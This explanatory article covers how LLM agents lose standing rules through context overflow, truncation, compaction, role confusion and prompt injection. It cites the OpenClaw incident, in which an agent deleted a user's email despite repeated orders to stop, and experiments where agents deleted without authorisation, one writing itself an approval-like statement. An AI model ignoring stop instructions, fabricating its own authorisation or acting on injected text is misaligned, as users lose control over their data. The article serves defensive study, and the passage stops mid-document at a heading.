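# Context-window manipulation in LLM agents: overflow, attention hijacking and session confusion

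## What an agent's context contains and how the model reads it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given. An LLM agent combines a model with software that carries out the requests in the model's output, such as searching the web or deleting an email, and returns the results to the model as more text. Much of what governs an agent on a particular job, including what it must not do, exists only in the context, which is the text the model receives before each step.

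Context-window manipulation covers several ways, accidental or hostile, that the context stops governing the agent. The text can outgrow the available space (overflow). Hostile passages can shift the model's internal weighting away from legitimate instructions (attention hijacking). The model or its software can also mistake text from one speaker, user or task for text from another (session confusion). All three depend on how software assembles the context and how the model processes it.

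### An email assistant in three steps

Suppose a developer builds an email assistant that must ask the user before deleting anything, and a user tells it to clear out last month's newsletters. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a block of text. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run one of the harness's functions. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the previous input and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent.

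For the email assistant, three passes through the loop might look like this:

| Text the model receives | Who wrote it | Sent in call |
|---|---|---|
| "You manage this user's mailbox. Ask the user before you delete any message." | Developer | 1, 2, 3 |
| "search_mail finds messages by keyword and date. read_mail opens one message. delete_mail removes one message." | Developer | 1, 2, 3 |
| "Clear out last month's newsletters." | User | 1, 2, 3 |
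| search_mail, "newsletter", November | Model, in call 1 | 2, 3 |
| A list of 41 senders and subject lines | The 41 senders, by way of the mail server | 2, 3 |
| read_mail, message 17 | Model, in call 2 | 3 |
| The full text of message 17 | Whoever sent message 17 | 3 |

On the third call, the model still follows the restriction. It returns a question that identifies message 17 as an invoice and checks whether the assistant should delete the other 40.

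The first row is the system prompt, which contains the developer's general instructions. The rows below it contain the tool descriptions, then a user turn, then tool calls alternating with tool results. Many harnesses also add retrieved documents, which are passages a search component picked from a store such as a company handbook. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for these inputs, puts instructions, tool descriptions and behavioural constraints in the system message. It lists tool results under two labels, "tool" and "user", so in some agents a stranger's email may reach the model under the same label as the user's own request.

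The model keeps no memory between calls. Its weights, the internal numbers set during training, do not change with use. Codex therefore sends the whole history with each call. Bolin notes that the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. If the user changes the agent's permissions partway through a session, Codex appends a new message and leaves the outdated one above it.

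Other harnesses alter the history. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account, describes one that passes on only the first 1,000 tokens of any message longer than 10,000 tokens. Many harnesses replace the history with a summary when it grows too long. The restriction on deleting reaches the third call because the harness sent it a third time. If a harness dropped it, the model would have no way to tell that it had ever existed.

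### Tokens and the context window

Models process text as tokens, integers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a single character. Google estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, including its output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, tool definitions, every message, every tool result and the model's reasoning all count toward this limit.

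In late 2026 the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists a 1-million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2, with up to 128,000 tokens of output per request, and 200,000-token windows for many of its older models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a shared limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output for Gemini 4 Neon, and 1-million-token windows for Meta's Muse models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and the remaining 128,000 are for output.

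At Google's ratio, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. The sentence about asking before deleting is roughly ten tokens, or one part in a hundred thousand of a full million-token window. Agents can fill such windows because a single user request may trigger hundreds of tool calls.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives one sequence of tokens, without the rows and authorship column of the table above. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern for joining messages, has to express that structure within the sequence.

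OpenAI (2025) published the template for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Each message begins with a special token and the name of a role, followed by a second special token, the content, and a third special token that closes the message. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The developer message contains the developer's instructions and tool descriptions, and a tool result has the tool's name in place of the role. The input ends with the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues. The special tokens are in the same vocabulary as ordinary words. The token that opens a message is number 200006, and the one that closes it is number 200007.

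Role markers began as a formatting trick. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that a model given the question "What is 1+1?" might once have continued with "What is 2+2?" Users learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, so that an answer became the likely continuation. Developers later replaced those words with special tokens and used the roles for more and more purposes, including marking whom the model should trust.

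### How attention combines the tokens

Inside the model, tokens affect one another through a calculation named attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to other tokens' searches, and the value is the information it passes on. To update one token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, and each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

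output = softmax(q · k / √d) × v

Here q · k measures how well the query matches the key. Both are lists of d numbers, and q · k is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Take the three tokens "ask", "before" and "deleting", and let the model update the last one. The lists have four entries, so √d is 2. Suppose the query of "deleting" gives matches of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. The scores are then 2, 0 and 1. For simplicity each value is a single number, which stands for how strongly the token pushes the output towards stopping to ask. Now swap the middle token for one whose key gives a match of 6, hence a score of 3, and leave everything else alone:

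| Token | Value | Score | Weight | Score after the swap | Weight after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| middle token | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |
| deleting | 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.09 |

The output falls from 7.6 to 2.8. The key, value and score of "ask" are unchanged, but its weight has dropped by almost two thirds because the weights must add up to 1 and another token now has the larger share. A real model runs many such calculations in parallel in each of its many layers, so a token with a low weight in one of them may still affect the final output.

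### Why a role is a learned signal

The attention formula has no term for authority. The one hard restriction in models that generate text is a mask that stops each token from drawing on later tokens, and this mask normally depends on the order of the text, not on who wrote it. A role marker is processed like any other token, with a query, a key and a value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts conventional programs, which have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, with agents, which hold everything in a single memory divided by separators.

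Any effect the markers have on the model comes from training. Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over anything in third-party content (*On Task, Off Track*, 2026). To teach the last part, they fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples in which the data contains planted instructions and the correct response ignores them (*SecPO*, 2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this kind of training lowers the risk without eliminating it, and adds that researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents.

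Ye and colleagues tested how models internally represent the role of a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell from the model's internal state which marker surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the probes on real user messages that they had relabelled as tool output. Across four open models, the probes gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88% and the tool role never more than 20%, so in these models the style of a message outweighed its label. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Attackers exploit this reliance on style by forging roles.

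OpenAI's documentation treats prompt text as a way to influence a model's output without guaranteeing it. A developer can describe a fixed reply format in the prompt, but OpenAI warns that the model may not follow it and that a guarantee requires separate code to constrain the output. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises developers to state in the prompt that the user's instructions outrank those in skill files, the reusable instruction files that an agent loads. Similarly, the email assistant's system prompt makes it more likely to ask before deleting mail. A harness could enforce this by refusing to run delete_mail without a recorded confirmation.

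### Prompt injection, standing rules and trained refusals

Message 17 came from outside. If its sender had added a line telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to another address, that line would be a prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in content the model reads by someone with no authority to give it. Third-party content may legitimately contain guidance for the task, such as a note on how to unsubscribe, so a harness cannot solve the problem by stripping out every imperative sentence. Under the definition in *On Task, Off Track*, however, such content cannot authorise a departure from the user's request or the system prompt.

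A standing rule is an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force until someone with authority withdraws it. "Ask the user before you delete any message" is an example. The request to clear out the newsletters, by contrast, lapses once the assistant has done the job. Papers also call standing rules side constraints, governance constraints or policies.

A model learns trained refusals during training and needs no rule in the context to produce them. Ye and colleagues collected baselines for six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests, and found that plain requests and standard jailbreaks (known tricks for getting past refusals) succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. We can infer little from these rates about how well a model follows standing rules. Deleting an email is ordinarily harmless, and training could not have taught the model that this particular developer wants a confirmation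 first. However, the model may have learned a general habit of checking before it does something irreversible, so it may ask even when the rule is no longer in its input.

### Four questions about a rule

When an agent breaks a standing rule, investigators should first check whether the rule was in the input for that call. If they have a log of the exact input, they can search it without running the model. A log of the conversation is not enough, because the harness may have sent the model a shorter version.

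A rule can also be present in altered form. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires that a rule reach the model "present, sound, and correctly bound". A rule is sound if it permits nothing that the original forbade. If the original was "ask before deleting any message", then "ask before deleting important messages" is unsound because it lets the assistant delete other messages without asking. A rule is correctly bound if it still applies to what it was meant to cover. "Never delete the second message" can survive word for word and still protect the wrong email after the harness re-sorts the list. Checking whether a rule is intact therefore requires comparing its text with the original and checking what each refers to.

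To find out whether the rule influences the output, an experimenter has to run the model with and without the rule, or vary the amount of text around it, and compare what the agent does. Inspecting the input is not enough. Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe action in 90 behavioural trials and concluded that a missing policy does not by itself establish unsafe behaviour.

Finally, the model must attribute the rule, and the text that competes with it, to the right source. Even when the deletion rule is intact in its context and influences its behavior, an assistant may delete 40 messages because it mistook a line in message 17 for the user's confirmation.

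## Overflow: what happens when the input exceeds the window

Suppose the user now asks the email assistant to sort ten years of mail. The tool results will eventually exceed the context window, which is called overflow. The provider's server, the framework (a library for building harnesses) or the harness itself must then reject the request, cut the input or shorten it. The model has no part in this decision because it processes only the tokens that reach it. Designers of these systems have chosen different ways to handle overflow.

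### Rejecting the request

OpenAI's API rejects oversized inputs by default with a 400 (bad request) error, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* shows a local model server with an 8,192-token window returning the same error for an 8,860-token request. The Strands Agents framework raises its own error when the messages, system prompt and tool definitions together exceed the window.

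Anthropic's API used to reject a request if the input plus the maximum output exceeded the window. For Claude 4.5 and later models, the API accepts the request. If the output then reaches the window limit, generation stops and the API returns the reason. Earlier turns stay in the input in full, so the overflow cuts off part of the answer but doesn't remove any rules from the input.

An error is the safest outcome for a standing rule, because the model never acts on a partial input. But an error also stops the agent mid-task, so harnesses usually catch it and retry with less text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first retries with a smaller output allowance. If no reduction is enough, it compacts the conversation, replacing older history with a shorter version. Compaction can remove a rule even when the API itself never cuts anything.

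### Dropping part of the history

Developers can avoid overflow errors from OpenAI's API by setting truncation to "auto". The API then drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The earlier wording in OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* describes dropping items from the middle instead. If the user's first message was "never touch anything from my landlord", the API would drop it early under the current wording, but would probably have kept it under the older one. Open Responses, a specification for APIs of this kind, lets each service decide how "auto" truncates, so the same setting may remove different text on different servers.

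"Auto" has also cut inputs far below the limit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported sending GPT-5.2 a single block of text that counted as 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto". The model's window is 400,000 tokens. They noticed the loss only because they compared token counts. When one developer split a text of the same length into two items of about 68,000 tokens each, nothing was lost, which suggests an undocumented cap on each item.

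OpenAI's separate Realtime API, for spoken conversations, also drops messages from the beginning, though developers can turn this off and receive an error instead, according to OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation*. One of the truncation settings refers to "post-instruction" tokens. A developer in *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?* inferred from that phrase that the system message stays. That is a reasonable guess, but developers should not have to guess whether the system message is kept.

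Ollama, a program for running open models locally, protects the system message more explicitly. An older version of its source code works backwards from the newest message, adding older ones until the total exceeds the window, but it always includes the latest message and every system message, regardless of length. It records the cut only in the debug log. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a course page on Ollama, describes the same behaviour and notes that a user with default logging will see no sign of it. Under this scheme, the email assistant keeps the developer's rule about deletion and loses the user's remark about the landlord.

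Overflow is also much more likely on such systems than the million-token windows of the leading models suggest. Ollama's *Context length* lists a default window of 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that, but recommends at least 64,000 for agents.

Protecting the system message works only while it and the latest message both fit in the window. In October 2025 a user of RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from documents, posted an Ollama server log in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*. Ollama had cut a prompt from 4,339 tokens to 4,096, with a "keep" value of 4. The manual for llama.cpp, a related program, is hosted by Debian and defines "keep" as the number of tokens to preserve from the start of the prompt. The user complained that the cut removed the instruction and made the model hallucinate,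 as one would expect if the 243 missing tokens came from just after the first four. A December 2024 log in *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc* records the same kind of cut, from 2,527 tokens to 2,048.

LangChain, a popular framework, has a wrapper for one local text-generation server. Once a prompt exceeds a set length (2,048 tokens by default), the wrapper removes tokens from the start, which is normally where the system prompt is.

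### Choosing what to remove, or summarising it

Some systems choose what to drop by type or relevance instead of age. With automatic truncation on, Cohere's API splits the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and discards the least relevant. According to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the API never drops the last few messages, and returns an error if they do not fit. In an example from Kani's *Build the Chat Prompt*, a developer marks certain messages as "always included", and the others are included only if space remains.

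Anthropic offers tool result clearing, which deletes old tool results from the history. For the email assistant, this would remove the lists of newsletters and keep the user's requests. It suits agents because tool results take up most of their context, but it would also remove a rule the agent had read in a file, such as a company policy on keeping invoices.

For conversations that regularly approach the limit, Anthropic recommends compaction on its servers. OpenAI's API can start compaction when the input passes a threshold that the developer sets. The compacted output contains all the user's messages, followed by a single item that stands for the rest. The Claude app shows an error when a message is too long, and for paying users with code execution enabled, it summarises earlier messages when the conversation nears the limit, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages* explains.

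The settings that remove text differ in whether they protect the system message and whether anyone finds out:

| System and setting | What goes first | System message protected? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, "auto" | Oldest items | Not specified | None described; developers compared token counts |
| Cohere, automatic | Least relevant document chunks | Not specified | Error if the last messages do not fit |
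| Ollama, cut by message | Oldest messages | Yes | Debug log only |
| Ollama, cut by token | Text after the first few tokens | No | Warning in the server log |
| LangChain local wrapper | Leftmost tokens | No | Not specified |

A warning in a server log reaches whoever runs the server, but often not the person using the agent. Some systems do notify the user: in *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, users on Google's developer forum report seeing a message that the server had removed the oldest part of their conversation. One user found that the system then mixed up three or four conversations.

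A rule can also go missing when the window has plenty of room. A developer can continue a stored conversation on OpenAI's API by sending the identifier of the previous response. The API restores the earlier messages but does not carry over the "instructions" field. If a harness sets the deletion rule there on the first call and relies on the identifier afterwards, the second call won't include the rule.

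### The ring-buffer account

According to a popular account of overflow, excess text pushes the system prompt out of the model's memory. *Context window overflow*, a post on Amazon Web Services' security blog, describes the context window as a first-in, first-out ring buffer, a fixed-size store in which each new token displaces the oldest.

The post's example uses a 20-token window and, for simplicity, counts each word as one token. A 10-token system prompt tells a bot to be helpful and answer questions. The application adds the user's text and then two tokens that mark where the answer begins. An ordinary question about the largest US state takes four tokens, so the input is 16 tokens long and leaves room for the one-word answer.

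Next, a user sends a 21-token message telling the bot to call everyone a potato, followed by the same question. The input is now 10 + 21 + 2 = 33 tokens. This pushes out the first 13, which are the entire system prompt and the first three words of the user's message. The bot's five-token answer, which calls the user a potato and names Alaska, pushes out five more.

The arithmetic is right for systems that drop the oldest tokens, as some do. LangChain's wrapper removes tokens from the left, as in the diagram. Ollama has a "shift" option that removes old history when the conversation reaches the limit, instead of returning an error. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may use a rolling first-in, first-out window. But developers choose this behavior in the software around the model. The model has no buffer that fills up between calls, and an application on OpenAI's default setting would have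 returned an error. AWS concedes further down that oversized prompts may produce error messages, and that applications often impose a smaller limit than the model's.

Even in a system that does behave like a ring buffer, the example doesn't show whether the overflow changed the answer. The system prompt didn't forbid calling people potatoes, so a bot with a much larger window and its system prompt intact might well have given the same reply because the user asked for it. AWS would have had to run the same message with and without overflow to tell the two explanations apart.

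In a second example with the same gap, the prompt is a long, irrelevant error log with many spaces replaced by underscores to raise its token count, followed by the false statement that the storage service Amazon S3 is a compute engine. The model's answer repeats the falsehood, and AWS attributes this to overflow. However, the whole prompt is only about 2,000 characters long, which is around 500 tokens at Google's ratio and perhaps twice that for text of this kind. It would fit even in Ollama's smallest default window. AWS doesn't name the model or give its window size. A model may repeat a claim simply because it comes last in the prompt.

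The most alarming example is a supposed data leak. AWS asks a model about resetting a password, adds 10,000 copies of a five-character string, and then asks for the names of other users. The model returns a table listing John Doe, Jane Smith, Emily Johnson, Michael Williams and Sarah Brown, which AWS presents as sensitive information retrieved through overflow. John Doe is the standard American placeholder name, and the others are very common names. AWS does not match them to real users or try the request without the padding. A model asked for a list of users it does not have can easily invent one. The padding is 50,000 characters, so even at one token per character it would fit in a 200,000-token window.

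Overflow can remove instructions, as the RAGFlow log suggests. The AWS examples are weak evidence that an attacker gains control or extracts data by causing overflow.

### Eviction, weakening and misbinding

A May 2026 paper by Santos-Grueiro describes the loss more carefully. It defines policy-carriage integrity as the requirement that every applicable rule reach the model present, sound and correctly bound, and distinguishes three ways to lose it. Its running example is an agent that maintains a software repository under the rule "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds", where release artifacts are the finished files a project distributes.

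Eviction removes the rule from the input before the agent acts. As comments, test logs and planning notes accumulate, the harness drops the oldest text, and the model receives only a neutral request to finish the cleanup.

In semantic weakening, the rule that reaches the agent is unsound. A summary might read "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which leaves out the verification. A rewrite that is too strict, such as one that bans all deletion, makes the agent less useful, and Santos-Grueiro counts that separately.

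In misbinding, the rule reaches the model but is attached to the wrong object. If the rule refers to "the previous result", an agent could treat a successful check on one set of files as permission to delete another. Santos-Grueiro found a weaker experimental signal for misbinding than for the other failures tested.

Checking for any of these requires a list of applicable rules, and the harness must draw it up before it knows what the model will do. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to take every action that the available tools allow, look up the rules for each, and combine them:

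applicable rules = rules(action 1) ∪ rules(action 2) ∪ … ∪ rules(action n)

The symbol ∪ joins the sets, so a rule that applies to several actions appears once. The email assistant can search, read and delete, so its deletion rule must be in the input even for a call in which the model only searches. The list can therefore include rules that a call doesn't need, and with many tools it can grow long enough to cause a shortage of space itself.

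An attacker can exploit this without prompt injection. Santos-Grueiro assumes an outsider who controls only the length, placement, repetition, timing and framing of untrusted content, such as someone who submits a code change with enormous logs attached. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. Ordinary work can produce the same pressure by accident.

### Measuring the pressure

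The advertised context window overstates the space in which rules and data compete. Santos-Grueiro first subtracts what the harness cannot give up:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

Fixed overhead comprises the system and developer text, the tool descriptions and the final request. Reserved output is the space held back for the model's answer. The budget that remains has to hold any further standing rules, such as those given for this particular task, and the data. Pressure, written ρ, compares the data the harness would like to include with the space left for it after setting the rules aside:

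ρ = tokens of candidate data / tokens available for data

A window of 200,000 tokens with 16,000 of fixed overhead and 24,000 reserved for output has an effective budget of 160,000. If the rules take 2,000, 158,000 remain for data. If an agent has gathered 316,000 tokens of logs and documents, the pressure is 316,000 / 158,000 = 2, and the harness can pass on only half of them unless it shortens them. All the data fits when the pressure is 1 or less.

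Santos-Grueiro tested several methods of fitting text into the window on 25 synthetic cases, built from five typical agent designs at pressures from about 0.5 to 4. Without overflow, every method preserved the rules. Hard truncation, which cuts history to fit, failed in 7 of the 10 cases with moderate overflow and all 10 with severe overflow. A rolling summary failed equally often. The methods originally configured for each design did better, failing in 3 of the moderate cases and 4 of the severe ones. Methods that treat rules separately from other text, for instance by reinserting them word for word, preserved the rules in all 25 cases.

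Rules can go from intact to lost within a narrow range. In one recorded workflow, the rules were intact at a pressure of 0.179. At 1.013, just over the limit, hard truncation lost a rule and the rolling summary misbound one. In another test, of seven workflows with no model calls, truncation and summaries lost every rule at budgets of 96 and 160 tokens, kept one in seven at 320, and kept all of them at 512 and above. These budgets are tiny, but the results suggest that the outcome depends on whether the text fits, and that a large window is not harmful in itself.

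### Where the rule is stored

To test real frameworks, Santos-Grueiro used published records from Microsoft's AutoGen and from OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. The AutoGen records covered 1,672 moments from 90 customer-service tasks, and the OpenHands records covered 324 moments from five conversations. No input overflowed naturally. The highest pressure was 0.044 in the AutoGen records and 0.113 in the OpenHands records, so the fullest input used about a ninth of the available space.

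The experiment therefore imposed artificial limits on the same histories. It placed the rule either in protected system text or in an early message of the ordinary history, then raised the pressure in steps from 0.5 to 3. The percentages below are the share of moments at which the rule was preserved:

| Framework and method | Rule stored in | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
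| AutoGen, message buffer | History | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, head and tail of history | History | 43% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| AutoGen, token limit | History | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, token limit | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, summarising | History | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

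Under AutoGen's token limit and OpenHands' rolling method, rules were either all kept or all lost depending on where they were placed. In AutoGen, rules in the history were lost at a pressure of 0.5, when the data would have filled half the space, so developers who watch only the total number of tokens could miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro attributes the message buffer's losses to competition for places in the buffer, which can run out long before the window is full.

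Two other methods, one in each framework, kept every rule in the history at every pressure because they did not enforce the imposed limit. AutoGen's unbounded method exceeded the limit at every pressure, and the OpenHands method that leaves the history uncut exceeded it at pressures of 1 and above. A real server might reject such an input or truncate it in its own way.

The percentages are less precise than they look because Santos-Grueiro estimated lengths by counting words separated by spaces, not with the providers' tokenisers, and the OpenHands results rest on only five conversations. The experiment put the rule in the history on purpose, so it doesn't show how often developers do so. It also measured what reached the model, not what an agent then did. Within those limits, the email assistant's "ask before deleting" rule clearly belongs in protected system text, and the harness should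 copy the user's remark about the landlord there too.

When the input exceeds the window, the rolling method in OpenHands removes the rule altogether, while the summarising method leaves a weakened version. The second failure is harder to detect because a search of the input may still find a sentence about deletion.

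## Compaction: which instructions a summary leaves out

When the context window fills up, widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, mostly have a model summarise the history. Whether a user's rule is kept then depends on what that model writes.

### How compaction works

The harness tracks the length of the history and starts compaction when

history length ≥ α × context window

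where α is a fraction that the developer sets. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Many harnesses wait until the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

The harness then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such prompts. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but has no line about rules. The Pi prompt, which the agent program OpenClaw uses, has seven headings, including "Constraints & Preferences".

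The harness then replaces the old history with the summary. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the new context consists of the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The developer's rules in the system prompt stay unchanged. A rule that the user typed remains in context only if the summary includes it, although some systems, such as OpenAI's server-side compaction, also keep the user's messages alongside the summary.

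In Wang and colleagues' tests, compaction shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. For the email assistant, an accurate and useful summary of that length might record that the user wants ten years of mail sorted by year, that the assistant has finished 2016 to 2019, and that 2020 comes next. If it left out "never touch anything from my landlord", the model would start on 2020 with no sign that it should leave the landlord's messages alone. The next compaction would summarise this summary, so the rule could not come back unless someone repeated it.

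### The OpenClaw incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that the agent OpenClaw had deleted email from her inbox after she had told it to wait. OpenClaw is an open-source program, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's computer and can take over email, calendars and files (Krebs on Security, 2026).

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She ended her request with "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshots, which Django co-creator Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent carried on, with comments such as "Get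 ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", which Futurism's *Safety Last* also quotes. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails.

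Yue said the same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Most of the press repeated this explanation. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), an article for Fortune, likewise attributes the failure to an inbox too large for the safeguards Yue had tried on the test list.

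The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's posts. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, according to its story as reposted in PoweredByAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, notes that no session logs, full transcript or developer's postmortem is public. Outsiders cannot check whether the rule was missing when the deletions began without the exact input to the model.

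Another possible cause is a "be proactive" instruction left in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every one she could find, but told a commenter that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The harness may not have passed her messages to the model while it was working, but confirming that would also require logs. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction and apologised, but this isn't evidence of what its input contained earlier, because her complaint was in the context by then.

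### Repeating the failure under controlled conditions

Wang and colleagues built a similar inbox to test whether compaction could cause this behaviour. It held 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens, most of them from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. They told the agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". The harness did not block the deletion tool. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the Pi prompt and sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

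The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with a different phrase each time. They then repeated all 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first message after compaction.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, rule restated | 13 of 100 |

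The rule survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). These rates are less reliable than rates from 100 independent sessions would be, because the sessions share 20 histories. No group continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the increase from 0 to 30 sessions with deletions could partly reflect a later stage of the job. The fall from 30 to 13 is clearer evidence, because both groups started from the same summaries and mailbox.

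Restating the rule did not bring the number of failures back to zero, perhaps because a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had dropped the rule and turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam email. An agent that reads such a summary together with the restated rule has a task that conflicts with the rule. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and went on to delete eight emails.

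### ConPact

The inbox experiment covers one rule and one compactor. To measure more broadly, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, a set of tests that inserts standing rules into long histories, compacts the histories and checks which rules remain.

The test used 15 rules, three for each of five types. Action rules limit what the agent may do (draft emails but never send them), and information rules limit what it may reveal or read. Process rules govern how it works, such as requiring a web search before every answer. Preference rules choose between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units, and output rules fix the form of the reply. Each rule was inserted into 50 histories of each of three kinds, giving 750 cases per kind: chats with ChatGPT, tool-using agent sessions, and long research sessions in which the user speaks only once. Each history had to be about 100,000 tokens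 long, so about 128 separate chats or seven agent sessions were joined to make one. The research sessions were already long enough.

The rule came in the first user message and began "For the rest of this session", except in tests that varied its position or wording. GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the rule from the compacted text. A human annotator checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

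| Compactor | Agent sessions | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (selects tokens to keep) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
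| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17%, which matches the unweighted mean of these 24 figures but is a poor guide to any particular system. The first method's design almost guarantees that it loses a rule given in the first message. The four combinations of an open model and a prompt average 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, but it was tested on histories of 220,000 tokens and with fewer cases. Its results with the Pi prompt range from 6.7% to 98%. Most of the compactors did worst on the chats, perhaps because the chats jump between many topics and contain an average of 257 user messages.

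To see whether the loss matters for behaviour, the researchers gave a model the compacted text and a question with two possible answers, of which one obeyed the rule. Some models would pick the obedient answer anyway, so they corrected for that:

effective retention = (C − N) / (U − N)

C is the share of answers that obey the rule after compaction, N is the share with the full history but no rule, and U is the share when the rule comes directly after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on agent sessions, C was 60.7%, N was 46.1% and U was 98.4%. Effective retention, (C − N) / (U − N), is then 14.6 / 52.3, or about 28%, somewhat below the 36% of rules that survived as text.

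A two-way question is an artificial test, so the researchers also let the model respond freely with tools, using six of the rules on agent sessions. After compaction, its behavior complied with the rule in 31.8% of the cases that could be judged, compared with 27.8% when no rule was given and 99.7% when the rule was placed after the summary. In one example, the rule allowed only drafts, but when the model was asked to let Sarah know that the user would be late, it called the function that sends email.

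### Length, position, repetition and wording

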